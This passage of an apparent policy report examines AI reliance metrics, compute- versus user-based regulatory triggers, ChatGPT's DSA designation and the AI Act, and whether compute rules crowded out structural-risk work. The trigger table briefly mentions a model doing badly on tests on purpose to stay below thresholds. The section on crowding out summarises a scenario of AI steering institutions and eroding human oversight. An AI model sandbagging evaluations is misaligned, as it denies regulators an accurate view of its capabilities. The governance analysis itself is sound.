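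**The time needed to return to manual work.** Suppose the benefits office decides 480 claims a day with AI, and its five remaining officers can decide 120 without it. If hiring and training enough people to get back to 480 takes 60 working days, and capacity rises steadily over that time, the office will build up a backlog of 10,800 claims. An office that had kept ten officers would report the same number of tokens while using AI, but would start at 240 claims a day without it. Closing the remaining gap at the same pace would take 40 days and create a backlog of 4,800.

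Asking managers for an estimate isn't enough, given how badly the diary-keepers judged their own work. The office would have to switch the model off for a day and see what happens. The date should be random, because staff who know it in advance can hold back the hard cases, as METR's developers did. Outages, which give offices unplanned practice, may become rarer. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* gives a median of 1,166 user reports of ChatGPT problems per day in April 2026, down from 2,157 a year earlier, even though the service had grown.

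How much a sector relies on AI also depends on how many independent suppliers it has. Cheng thinks fears that one tool's outage would shut down a market are unwarranted, because large financial institutions use several competing tools. That is a good argument where institutions do use several, but a list of suppliers can overstate how many are independent. If 40 hospitals are split equally among eight vendors, and seven of the vendors use the same base model, a fault in that model affects 35 hospitals. The remaining vendor would also need enough spare computing power to serve those hospitals. ICTbusiness reports that disruption to Claude in early 2026 clustered partly around surges in demand, so a rush of customers from a failed service might bring down the next one.

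Cheng also warns that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini can all mislead investors in the same way, so a count of suppliers needs to be paired with a test of whether their models make the same errors.

### Who could demand the figures, and at what cost

AI companies have the token counts, but they mostly don't know whether a customer's staff review a decision or how long the customer would take to recover. A duty to report reliance would therefore have to apply to the organisations that use AI. New York's frontier AI law and the data-centre reports in Sanders's bill would not cover them.

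Governments could start with their own offices, where they can often order a count or a switch-off drill without a new law. Sector regulators could come next. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to prepare exit plans for services that support critical functions. Adding the base model behind each AI tool to that register would be a small change. For the rest of the economy, national statistics offices can often require firms to answer surveys, and China's official token survey shows that a state can at least assemble a national usage total. Surveys would give a rougher picture, because they can't test whether firms' answers about review and recovery are true.

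The three indicators should pose fairly little risk to privacy, because none of them requires anyone to read a prompt. Drills are harder on the public, because a claimant whose case falls on a switch-off day may wait longer for money. An office would need to exempt urgent claims and keep the drills short.

Companies have more to lose from disclosure. A vendor may regard which base model it uses as a trade secret, particularly if its product is little more than that model with a new label. If a sector has only two suppliers and a regulator publishes their combined sales, each can subtract its own and learn the other's. Attackers would want a list of hospitals that can't function without one company's model, and that company could use the list to identify customers that can't refuse a price rise. A regulator could keep the individual returns secret and publish only broad ranges for each sector's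 figures, such as the share of hospitals that would need more than a month to recover.

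## Should rules depend on how many people use a system?

Regulators can't examine every AI system closely, so most AI laws contain a trigger, a condition that determines which systems or companies take on extra duties. A capability-based trigger depends on what a model can do, measured directly through tests or indirectly through training compute. An exposure-based trigger is based on how many people or organisations use or depend on a system. This second type seems suited to harms that grow with use, although a count of users can miss most of the people a system affects. The European Commission first applied an exposure-based trigger to a chatbot in August 2026.

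### How the triggers compare

| | Capability-based trigger | Exposure-based trigger |
|---|---|---|
| When regulators can know | Before release, or even before training if the measure is compute | After release, once people have used the system for some months |
| Ease of measurement | Easy for training compute, hard for actual abilities | Easy for direct users, hard for people affected by someone else's use |
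| How a company could avoid it | Get more ability from less training compute, or do badly on tests on purpose | Split one service into two, or define "user" narrowly |
| Harms it tracks | Those that one person with one copy can cause | Those that grow as more people use the system |

Companies can get around both compute thresholds and user thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes techniques that improve a model while saving training compute, which could keep a developer below a compute threshold. One well-known method is to train a small model on a larger one's answers. The number of users is harder to hide, but companies normally count their own users and have some freedom in deciding who counts as one.

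The triggers also have different effects on older models. The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) points out that a model can therefore lose its classification when better ones appear, even though its risks and users have not changed. A rule based on user numbers would continue to cover an old model as long as enough people relied on it.

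### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries. The law's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT. OpenAI must comply with these rules by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

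The DSA's rules for very large services depend on a service's category as well as its number of users. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. ChatGPT can answer from what it learned in training, but it can also search the web. The Commission therefore called it a "hybrid service" that meets the definition, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains. An equally popular chatbot with no web search might not have been designated.

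The other category, online platforms, covers services such as Reddit that spread their users' posts to the public. According to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), that label would have given OpenAI a safe harbour, which protects hosts from legal liability for what other people post. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot such as Grok, which is inside a social network.

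The 159.1 million figure covers only users of ChatGPT's search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls them "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users, since most people use ChatGPT through its chat interface, which doesn't necessarily search the web.

It is also unclear how far the new duties extend beyond search. Stan reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. They compare the case to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging. The answer matters because people who want an essay or a letter drafted rarely need a web search.

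From January, OpenAI will have to do the following:

- **Assess systemic risks** every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains.
- **Reduce those risks** with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.
- **Accept outside checks** through a yearly independent audit, and set up a compliance department separate from the rest of the business.
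- **Share data** with regulators and with vetted researchers who study systemic risks.
- **Publish an archive** of the advertisements it shows.

Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6 per cent of its global annual revenue. But designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, as Search Engine Journal notes, and it doesn't limit how many people may use ChatGPT.

### Which of the four harms must OpenAI assess?

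The DSA requires a designated company to consider these systemic risks: the spread of illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights; threats to elections, civic discourse and public security; and harm to public health, children and people's physical or mental well-being.

Labour displacement isn't on the list. Hacker and colleagues describe the list as non-exhaustive, so OpenAI could assess job losses voluntarily. It would be a stretch to argue that the right to engage in work in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers job losses, since that right protects people from being barred from work and doesn't oblige anyone to hire them. Most displacement would also come from companies that build AI into their operations, which has little to do with a search engine.

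Epistemic erosion fits the DSA's list of risks best. The DSA expressly protects media pluralism, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should therefore assess how its choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's data access rules to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take clicks away from news sites. Researchers could now ask OpenAI for similar data, which may be the most useful result of the designation. Loss of skill is harder to place on the list, unless regulators interpret "well-being" broadly.

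The rules mostly don't cover the other two risks. Discrimination by a model is a fundamental rights matter, but a company that assesses only its own service won't discover that rival models reject the same people. The provisions on elections and civic discourse partly address gradual disempowerment, but not the influence people lose when governments and employers need them less.

### Reach in the AI Act

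The EU's AI Act uses both capability and exposure to define systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and it must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, rights or society.

The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Some of these criteria concern capability, such as test results and autonomy, while others concern exposure. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission must consider the number of registered end-users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Commission presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

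Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether reach could be enough for a model to count as posing systemic risk. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, consider it legally feasible to take reach into account. They cite an introductory recital to the Act, which says that a model should count if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant market impact due to its reach. On Hacker and colleagues' reading, the definition in the Act itself is narrower, and a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. If a small model discriminates just as badly as a frontier model, the discrimination doesn't qualify, however many people it affects.

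Hacker and colleagues probably have the better legal argument, because a recital can help interpret a law but can't override its articles. They dislike the result, though, and want the Act to recognise that any model can create systemic risk. It would then state separately which models the duties apply to, with explicit thresholds for compute, capability or company size.

The Commission does not yet appear to have designated any model because of its reach. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use Annex XIII to designate ESM3, a biological model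 trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. But that argument relies on the annex's mention of biological sequences and on what the model might help someone do, so it concerns capability rather than reach.

Designation might not help much in any case. It would bring the same duties as crossing the compute threshold, and the code of practice that explains those duties specifies four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Working from an earlier draft of the code, Röttger and colleagues thought developers could add tests for bias to the reports it requires. They could, but a developer that follows the code's priorities will spend most of its effort on other risks.

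ChatGPT falls under both the AI Act and the DSA, but this may mean less scrutiny than one would expect. Under another recital, regulators should presume that a model inside a designated search engine meets the AI Act's risk duties if the company complies with the DSA. The presumption fails only if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

### Counting a model's users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, but the study doesn't state the Commission's position.

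Röttger and colleagues propose that every company offering a model to more than a few thousand users send the regulator a monthly count for each model. The company would report how many registered users sent more than a set number of requests and how many customers called the model through software. It would count unregistered users by their internet addresses. The regulator would add up the figures from all companies, and a model's reach might become relevant once it had millions of users. Röttger and colleagues expect hundreds of companies to have to report.

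The total number of users matters because many companies can offer the same model. A developer may see only one customer when that customer's app has a million users, so the company that runs the app must report too. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts because they don't show how many people use a model, and surveys because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

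When counting AI users, Röttger and colleagues leave out people who only receive a decision or read a text that AI produced, because otherwise nearly every internet user would count. This is a workable way to measure a chatbot's audience, but in hiring it counts the recruiters and leaves out the applicants. The study also sets aside labour-market disruption and the use of models in critical settings such as healthcare and finance.

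Röttger and colleagues add that reach alone couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe, although they think it is almost certainly causing harm already. Their claim about catastrophe fits the biased answers they have in mind, but anyone persuaded by the argument for gradual disempowerment would dispute it.

### Four invented services

Suppose a regulator has to decide which of these services deserve attention:

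- **A frontier model for scientists**, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, has 2,000 expert users.
- **A small hiring model**, trained with 10^23 FLOP, runs inside the software of five vendors who supply most large employers. About 40,000 recruiters use the software, which screens 30 million applicants a year.
- **A consumer chatbot** with web search has 160 million monthly users in the EU. It runs on an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.
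- **An insurer's internal agents** settle claims that 3,000 employees used to handle. The insurer runs 20,000 copies of a free model, also trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and nobody outside the company uses them.

| Service | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 45 million users | Over 10,000 registered business users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model for scientists | Yes | No | No |
| Small hiring model | No | No | No |
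| Consumer chatbot | No | Yes | No |
| Insurer's internal agents | No | No | No |

The compute threshold rightly applies to the scientists' model, because one malicious user among the 2,000 might be enough to cause a disaster. The user threshold covers the chatbot, though under the DSA only because the chatbot can search the web.

No trigger covers the hiring model, which may have the most influence on who gets a job. Its developer has five business customers. The method proposed by Röttger and colleagues would also count the recruiters, raising the total to about 40,000, which is still far below a trigger in the millions. Counting applicants would give 2.5 million a month, which might meet that trigger but not the DSA's.

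The insurer's agents have no outside users, whether the company runs 20 of them or 20,000. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes a trigger based on how much agents do on their own, and extends the usual compute measures to inference. Measuring inference compute would distinguish 20 agents from 20,000, but it would treat agents that settle claims the same as agents that use the same amount of compute to design kitchens. A training-compute threshold wouldn't apply to the insurer even if the free model were ten times larger, because the duties would fall on whoever trained it.

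Combining the compute and user thresholds would not cover all four services. A rule requiring a system to meet both would cover none of them. Illinois's law similarly requires both massive training compute and high revenue, which limits it to a few rich developers. A rule requiring only one of the two thresholds would cover the scientists' model and the chatbot, but not the hiring model or the agents.

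### Late, unfair to popular products, and blind to business use

ChatGPT's history supports the complaint that exposure triggers act late. Its search function averaged 41.3 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold, according to Search Engine Land. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported the next figure, published that October, as 120.4 million. The Commission took ten more months to designate the service, and the duties begin more than four months after designation. Meanwhile, the audience grew to an average of 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

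Much of that delay came from the argument over whether a chatbot is a search engine, so the next designation could be quicker. A regulator could also act on growth instead of waiting for a service to reach a set number of users. A service that had gone from 11.2 million to 41.3 million users in six months was clearly going to pass 45 million soon. Delay matters even for slow harms if they are hard to undo. For example, if a newspaper closes after losing its readers to AI summaries, a later audit that identifies the cause won't reopen it.

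Another objection is that user thresholds penalize companies for making popular products. A company with 44 million users, just under the DSA's threshold, has a reason to stop growing. Popularity isn't evidence of harm either, since a spelling checker could have 100 million users and harm none of them. The DSA partly answers this objection by requiring companies to assess their risks first and then address the ones they find. Duties could also rise in steps, starting with a simple usage report at 5 million users. User thresholds also place the costs on companies that can usually afford them, whereas critics of compute rules worry that fixed costs will keep small developers out.

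The objection about business use is the most damaging, because all four risks depend heavily on what organisations do with AI. When employers, banks and ministries buy a model through a vendor or download it, the people affected do not appear in anyone's user count.

Röttger and colleagues warn that adding a criterion based on the number of users could draw attention away from dangerous capabilities, which some people consider the more urgent problem. Regulators would also need staff who understand both bioweapons and bias, and bias is a politically contentious subject.

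### Triggers based on purpose and dependence

A staged design would use each measure when it becomes available. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities before release, report usage afterwards, and assess wider effects once usage passed a threshold. This would be a clear improvement for chatbots, but it would not change how the rules treat the hiring model.

The AI Act also has a trigger that covers hiring tools, which is their purpose. Recruitment tools count as high-risk whatever their training compute or number of users. According to the European Commission, their providers must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). But a rule based only on purpose treats a tool that one employer uses the same as one that every employer uses. Five vendors could each pass their own checks without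 anyone noticing that they all sell the same model.

A trigger based on sector dependence would fill this gap by applying when more than a set share of a sector's important decisions relied on one base model. In hiring, the danger rises slowly at first and then very fast. Suppose someone applies to five employers chosen at random.

| Share of employers using one base model | Chance that all five use it |
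|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 75% | 24% |
| 90% | 59% |

A trigger at 50 per cent would therefore apply early enough to help. The regulator could then have all the vendors' tools tested on the same applications, and require an alternative if the tools rejected the same qualified people.

Financial regulation offers a precedent. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, regulators identify critical technology suppliers partly by how many important institutions rely on them and how hard they would be to replace. A bank's supplier can qualify even if the public has never heard of it.

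Sector triggers have practical problems. Vendors would have to disclose their base models, and the regulator would have to define each sector and update each model's share as vendors switched models. The regulator would also have to decide who takes on the duties. A university that published a free model years ago shouldn't face an audit because five companies later built hiring tools on it, so the duties would suit the vendors and employers better.

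The threshold would still not cover the insurer's agents unless its rivals ran the same model. That is the right result for monoculture, because customers can still go elsewhere if one insurer makes mistakes, but the wrong one for labour displacement. If ten insurers each used a different model to replace 3,000 employees, 30,000 people would lose their jobs and no model would pass the threshold.

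The effect on those workers depends on how much of the sector's work AI does in total, which no single company controls. A trigger could still be useful if it started public measures instead of imposing duties on companies. Retraining money or longer unemployment benefits could start automatically when AI's share of a sector's work passed a certain level, much as the token tax in the House bill would rise with unemployment.

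## Has the focus on compute crowded out work on structural risk?

Compute thresholds are law in the EU and three American states, while triggers based on how much a sector depends on AI are still ideas. Some critics argue that attention to the most advanced models has drawn effort away from addressing slower harms. The evidence partly supports them when it comes to how regulators define risk, but it is too limited to show that money or skilled people have moved away from work on those harms.

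### What the charge claims

To show that the focus on compute crowded out work on structural risk, critics need to show that there would have been more of that work if policymakers had cared less about compute. Showing that compute rules get more attention than job losses isn't enough. Crowding out could have happened through four channels, and each would leave different evidence.

| Channel | How crowding out would happen | Evidence it would leave |
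|---|---|---|
| Money | A funder pays for work on frontier models out of a fixed budget | Grants for structural work that shrank as the others grew |
| Skilled people | Researchers and officials move to better-funded topics | Career moves, and unfilled posts on structural topics |
| Legislative time | A committee spends its few hearing days on thresholds | Bills on jobs or hiring that stalled while a compute bill advanced |
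| Framing | Officials come to see AI risk as a matter of what a frontier model can do | Legal definitions that leave out harms from widespread use |

Framing can matter even when budgets are growing, because it affects what the new money is for.

Most critics object to warnings of human extinction rather than to compute rules themselves. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued that year that putting hypothetical harms first diverts resources and legislators' attention. Compute thresholds are part of this dispute because legislators wrote them mainly to address catastrophes.

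### Why countable and visible risks might attract the rules

Legislators need conditions that a court can apply, and training compute is easy to count. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much influence citizens have lost, and Goemans and colleagues think even the present effects of AI's spread are difficult to estimate. A compute rule is therefore easier to write. The office that enforces it will tend to hire people who understand training runs, and they may well propose more rules of the same kind.

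This helps explain why compute rules came first, but it doesn't show that they crowded out work on structural risk. Structural risks would be no easier to measure if nobody had thought of counting FLOP, so rules on them might have taken just as long.

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments neglect slow, invisible dangers in favour of visible crises, and that this "policy myopia" is itself a cause of disempowerment. Sahoo imagines a future in which very capable AI systems steer institutions' attention towards whatever provokes the most outrage. Each crisis takes money and analysts away from prevention, until nobody is left to plan it. Officials hand more decisions to AI and gradually lose the ability to challenge it, so the values initially built into these systems become hard to change.

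Sahoo models human decision-making capacity, *C*, from one year to the next:

*C* next year = *C* × (1 − *δD* − *α*)

Here *D* is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, *δ* is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and *α* is an extra loss in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09, so an institution that delegates everything loses 17 per cent of its capacity a year, or about half in four years. In the simulation, capacity falls past the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With standard safeguards, such as formal channels for challenging AI decisions, this takes 25 to 35 years. But the equation doesn't allow capacity to grow, for instance through hiring or training, so the predicted decline is largely built into the model.

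The paper also cites a fall in American spending on prevention since 2007 as evidence. Its figures are hard to trust, because it treats about $150 billion as most of the federal budget, which was then around $2.7 trillion.

Sahoo never discusses compute rules, and the argument could even support them. One of its examples of neglected prevention is biosecurity, which loses out to emergency spending on pandemics. Compute thresholds are partly meant to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks, and acting early in this way is the kind of foresight Sahoo says governments lack.

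### What the EU's code makes developers assess

The framing claim is the easiest to check, because laws and codes define the risks they cover. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also use a list of examples to look for other systemic risks, but they judge for themselves which ones their models pose.

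| Risk | On the mandatory list? | Closest examples left to the developer's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | No; "loss of control" means being unable to direct or shut down a model | Democratic processes, concentration of power |
| Algorithmic monoculture | No | Non-discrimination, critical sectors |
| Labour displacement | No | Economic security |
| Epistemic erosion | Only deliberate manipulation on a large scale or of powerful people | Freedom of information, false content |

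The code follows the AI Act in covering only risks specific to the most advanced models' capabilities, so a developer that considers job losses can still dismiss them if a less advanced model could replace the same clerks. If a risk grows with a model's reach, the code treats that as only a contributing feature. For any risk that qualifies, the developer must decide what level is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of model capability, though the code allows other criteria for risks outside the mandatory four.

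The critics are therefore largely right about the code's framing, but compute may not be the cause, because a code without any mention of training compute could have listed the same four risks. The experts who chaired the drafting attribute its narrow scope to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which is about capability. They also want the European Commission to explore thresholds based on factors other than compute.

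Other rules, such as the AI Act's requirements for hiring tools, can cover what the code leaves out. However, those requirements start more than two years after the duties for the largest models. The later start fits critics' concern that frontier models are taking up officials' time, but late technical standards and industry lobbying could also explain it.

### Papers, grants and pages

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' dealt with high-risk areas of real-world use, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. Companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release.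 Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk.

Strauss and colleagues don't test either explanation, and their study isn't about compute rules. University researchers, who mostly have no AI products to protect, neglected these areas almost as much as companies did. One reason may be that outsiders can't get data on how people use AI, a problem that Strauss and colleagues emphasise. Their count also misses much structural work because it relies on keywords in titles and abstracts. The keywords include "hiring" but nothing about unemployment or job loss.

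Very few papers at the main machine-learning conferences are about compute governance. By one automated count, three of these conferences accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety between 2019 and 2026, of which only 26 were about policy and governance of any kind. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, accounted for 657. If computer scientists have left structural topics, they have more likely moved to technical safety research than to compute policy. Policy researchers mostly publish elsewhere, so this count is weak evidence of what they study.

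The few available grant figures don't show that funders abandoned work on AI's present harms after warnings of extinction became prominent in spring 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. But these figures are from before most compute thresholds became law, and the recipients may have done little work on risks such as gradual disempowerment.

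The *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts prepare for governments, gives a rough measure of official attention to systemic risks. The 2025 report (Bengio, 2025) devoted about 39 of its 96 pages on risk to them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) devoted about 12 of 52 such pages.

| Systemic risk | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
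| Labour markets | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | No section | 7 |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | 5 | No section |
| Environment, privacy, copyright and the global research divide | 25 | No section |
| Share of all pages on risk | 41% | 23% |

The fall from 41 to 23 per cent, which looks like crowding out, comes entirely from the topics in the fourth row. Without them, the share rose from 15 to 23 per cent, and labour markets kept about a tenth of the pages. The most important loss here is the section on market concentration and single points of failure, the topic closest to monoculture. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a United Nations panel that covers broader concerns. This is again a choice about framing that doesn't depend on compute.

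### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether public opinion shows such a distraction, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated AI's risks and benefits, including which outcomes AI could cause, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

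The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people throughout considered more likely than existential ones. The one possible exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

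This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't simply displace people's other worries. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read only a few headlines. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The result also can't show whether work on one risk takes money and time from work on the other. People can worry more about extinction and unemployment at once, but a foundation can't spend the same $10 million on both, and a committee has limited hearing days. A few officials and grant-makers allocate these resources, and they respond to donors, party leaders and lobbyists as well as to public opinion. A legislature could do nothing about jobs for years even if public concern stayed high. Alarm about extinction could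 also persuade a government to spend more on every kind of AI policy.

Public opinion may even help draw attention to some structural risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced sustained public action, whereas concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. A politician looking for votes therefore has a reason to take up labour displacement. Monoculture is harder to campaign on, because rejected applicants rarely know that several employers used the same model.

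### What compute policy may have added

Defenders of compute rules can reply that these rules require few resources because they apply to few companies. The chairs of the EU code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties under its safety chapter. They supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff, out of 200 implementing the whole AI Act. Half the staff is a large share for so few companies, so this could crowd out work on structural risk within that office. But much of the work on job losses would fall to labour ministries and statistics offices, which have their own staff.

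Some institutions with expertise in compute now also study AI's spread. Epoch AI, long known for tracking the compute used in training, estimates how much human work the world's chips could do. GovAI, which published Ord's report on inference scaling, employs Sam Manning, who co-wrote a 2026 study of how well American workers could adapt to losing their jobs to AI. The writing group for the 2026 safety report included Sastry, a lead author on compute governance. It also included Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Kasirzadeh. None of these last three was in the 2025 writing group. This looks more like a field broadening than one topic driving out another, although co-authors may still compete for grants.

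Legislators have also begun to use limits on computing to seek protections for workers and communities. A federal bill, for example, would freeze data centre construction until Congress acts on job displacement and other issues. Compute governance deserves only part of the credit, since data centres would have met local opposition over electricity and water even without training thresholds.

### The case for resilience

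Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policy should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technologies slowly, and that many of its risks are best managed where people use it. Their proposals include better monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails, and stronger institutions such as a free press and fair labour markets.

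Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose non-proliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because it is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. If they are right, strict licensing based on compute could make society less resilient as well as take up legislators' time. The objection is weaker for a compute threshold that only requires reports, since they also want governments to collect more evidence about AI.

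Resilience spending would probably help with more of the four structural risks than another round of model tests would. A benefits office that can return to manual work is safer whether its model fails because of a cyberattack or an ordinary bug. But resilience is a poor defence against a harm that happens once and can't be undone, so there is still a case for using thresholds as a filter for catastrophic risks. Resilience has also gained official attention. Bengio and colleagues included an eight-page section on building societal resilience, which had no section of its own in the 2025 edition.

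### What would show displacement

A falling share of the budget doesn't prove that structural risk work has been crowded out. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on AI, including $2 million on structural risk. A year later it spends $30 million, including $3 million on structural risk. The share has halved, but funding for structural work has risen by $1 million. Crowding out would be much more plausible if the total had stayed at $10 million and structural funding had fallen to $1 million while spending on compute projects grew.

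Records of individual decisions would be stronger evidence of crowding out. They might show that a funder rejected a study of hiring algorithms to pay for one on chip monitoring, or that a committee dropped a clause on jobs to save time for a compute threshold. Interviews with researchers who changed topics could show whether they switched because of funding or because they changed their minds about which risk was greater.

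Researchers could also count bills on hiring algorithms and job losses in California, New York and Illinois before and after those states adopted compute thresholds, and compare the change with that in similar states without thresholds. A drop only in the three states with thresholds would support the critics. President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order is a poor test because the order also covered bias and job displacement, so revoking it ended support for both kinds of work at once.

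Revisions of the EU code could help show whether the compute threshold is what keeps structural risks off its list of mandatory risks. The code's chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. If the EU replaced the threshold with capability tests but kept the same four mandatory risks, this would suggest that structural risks are left out because of the focus on frontier capabilities, rather than the use of compute to measure those capabilities.
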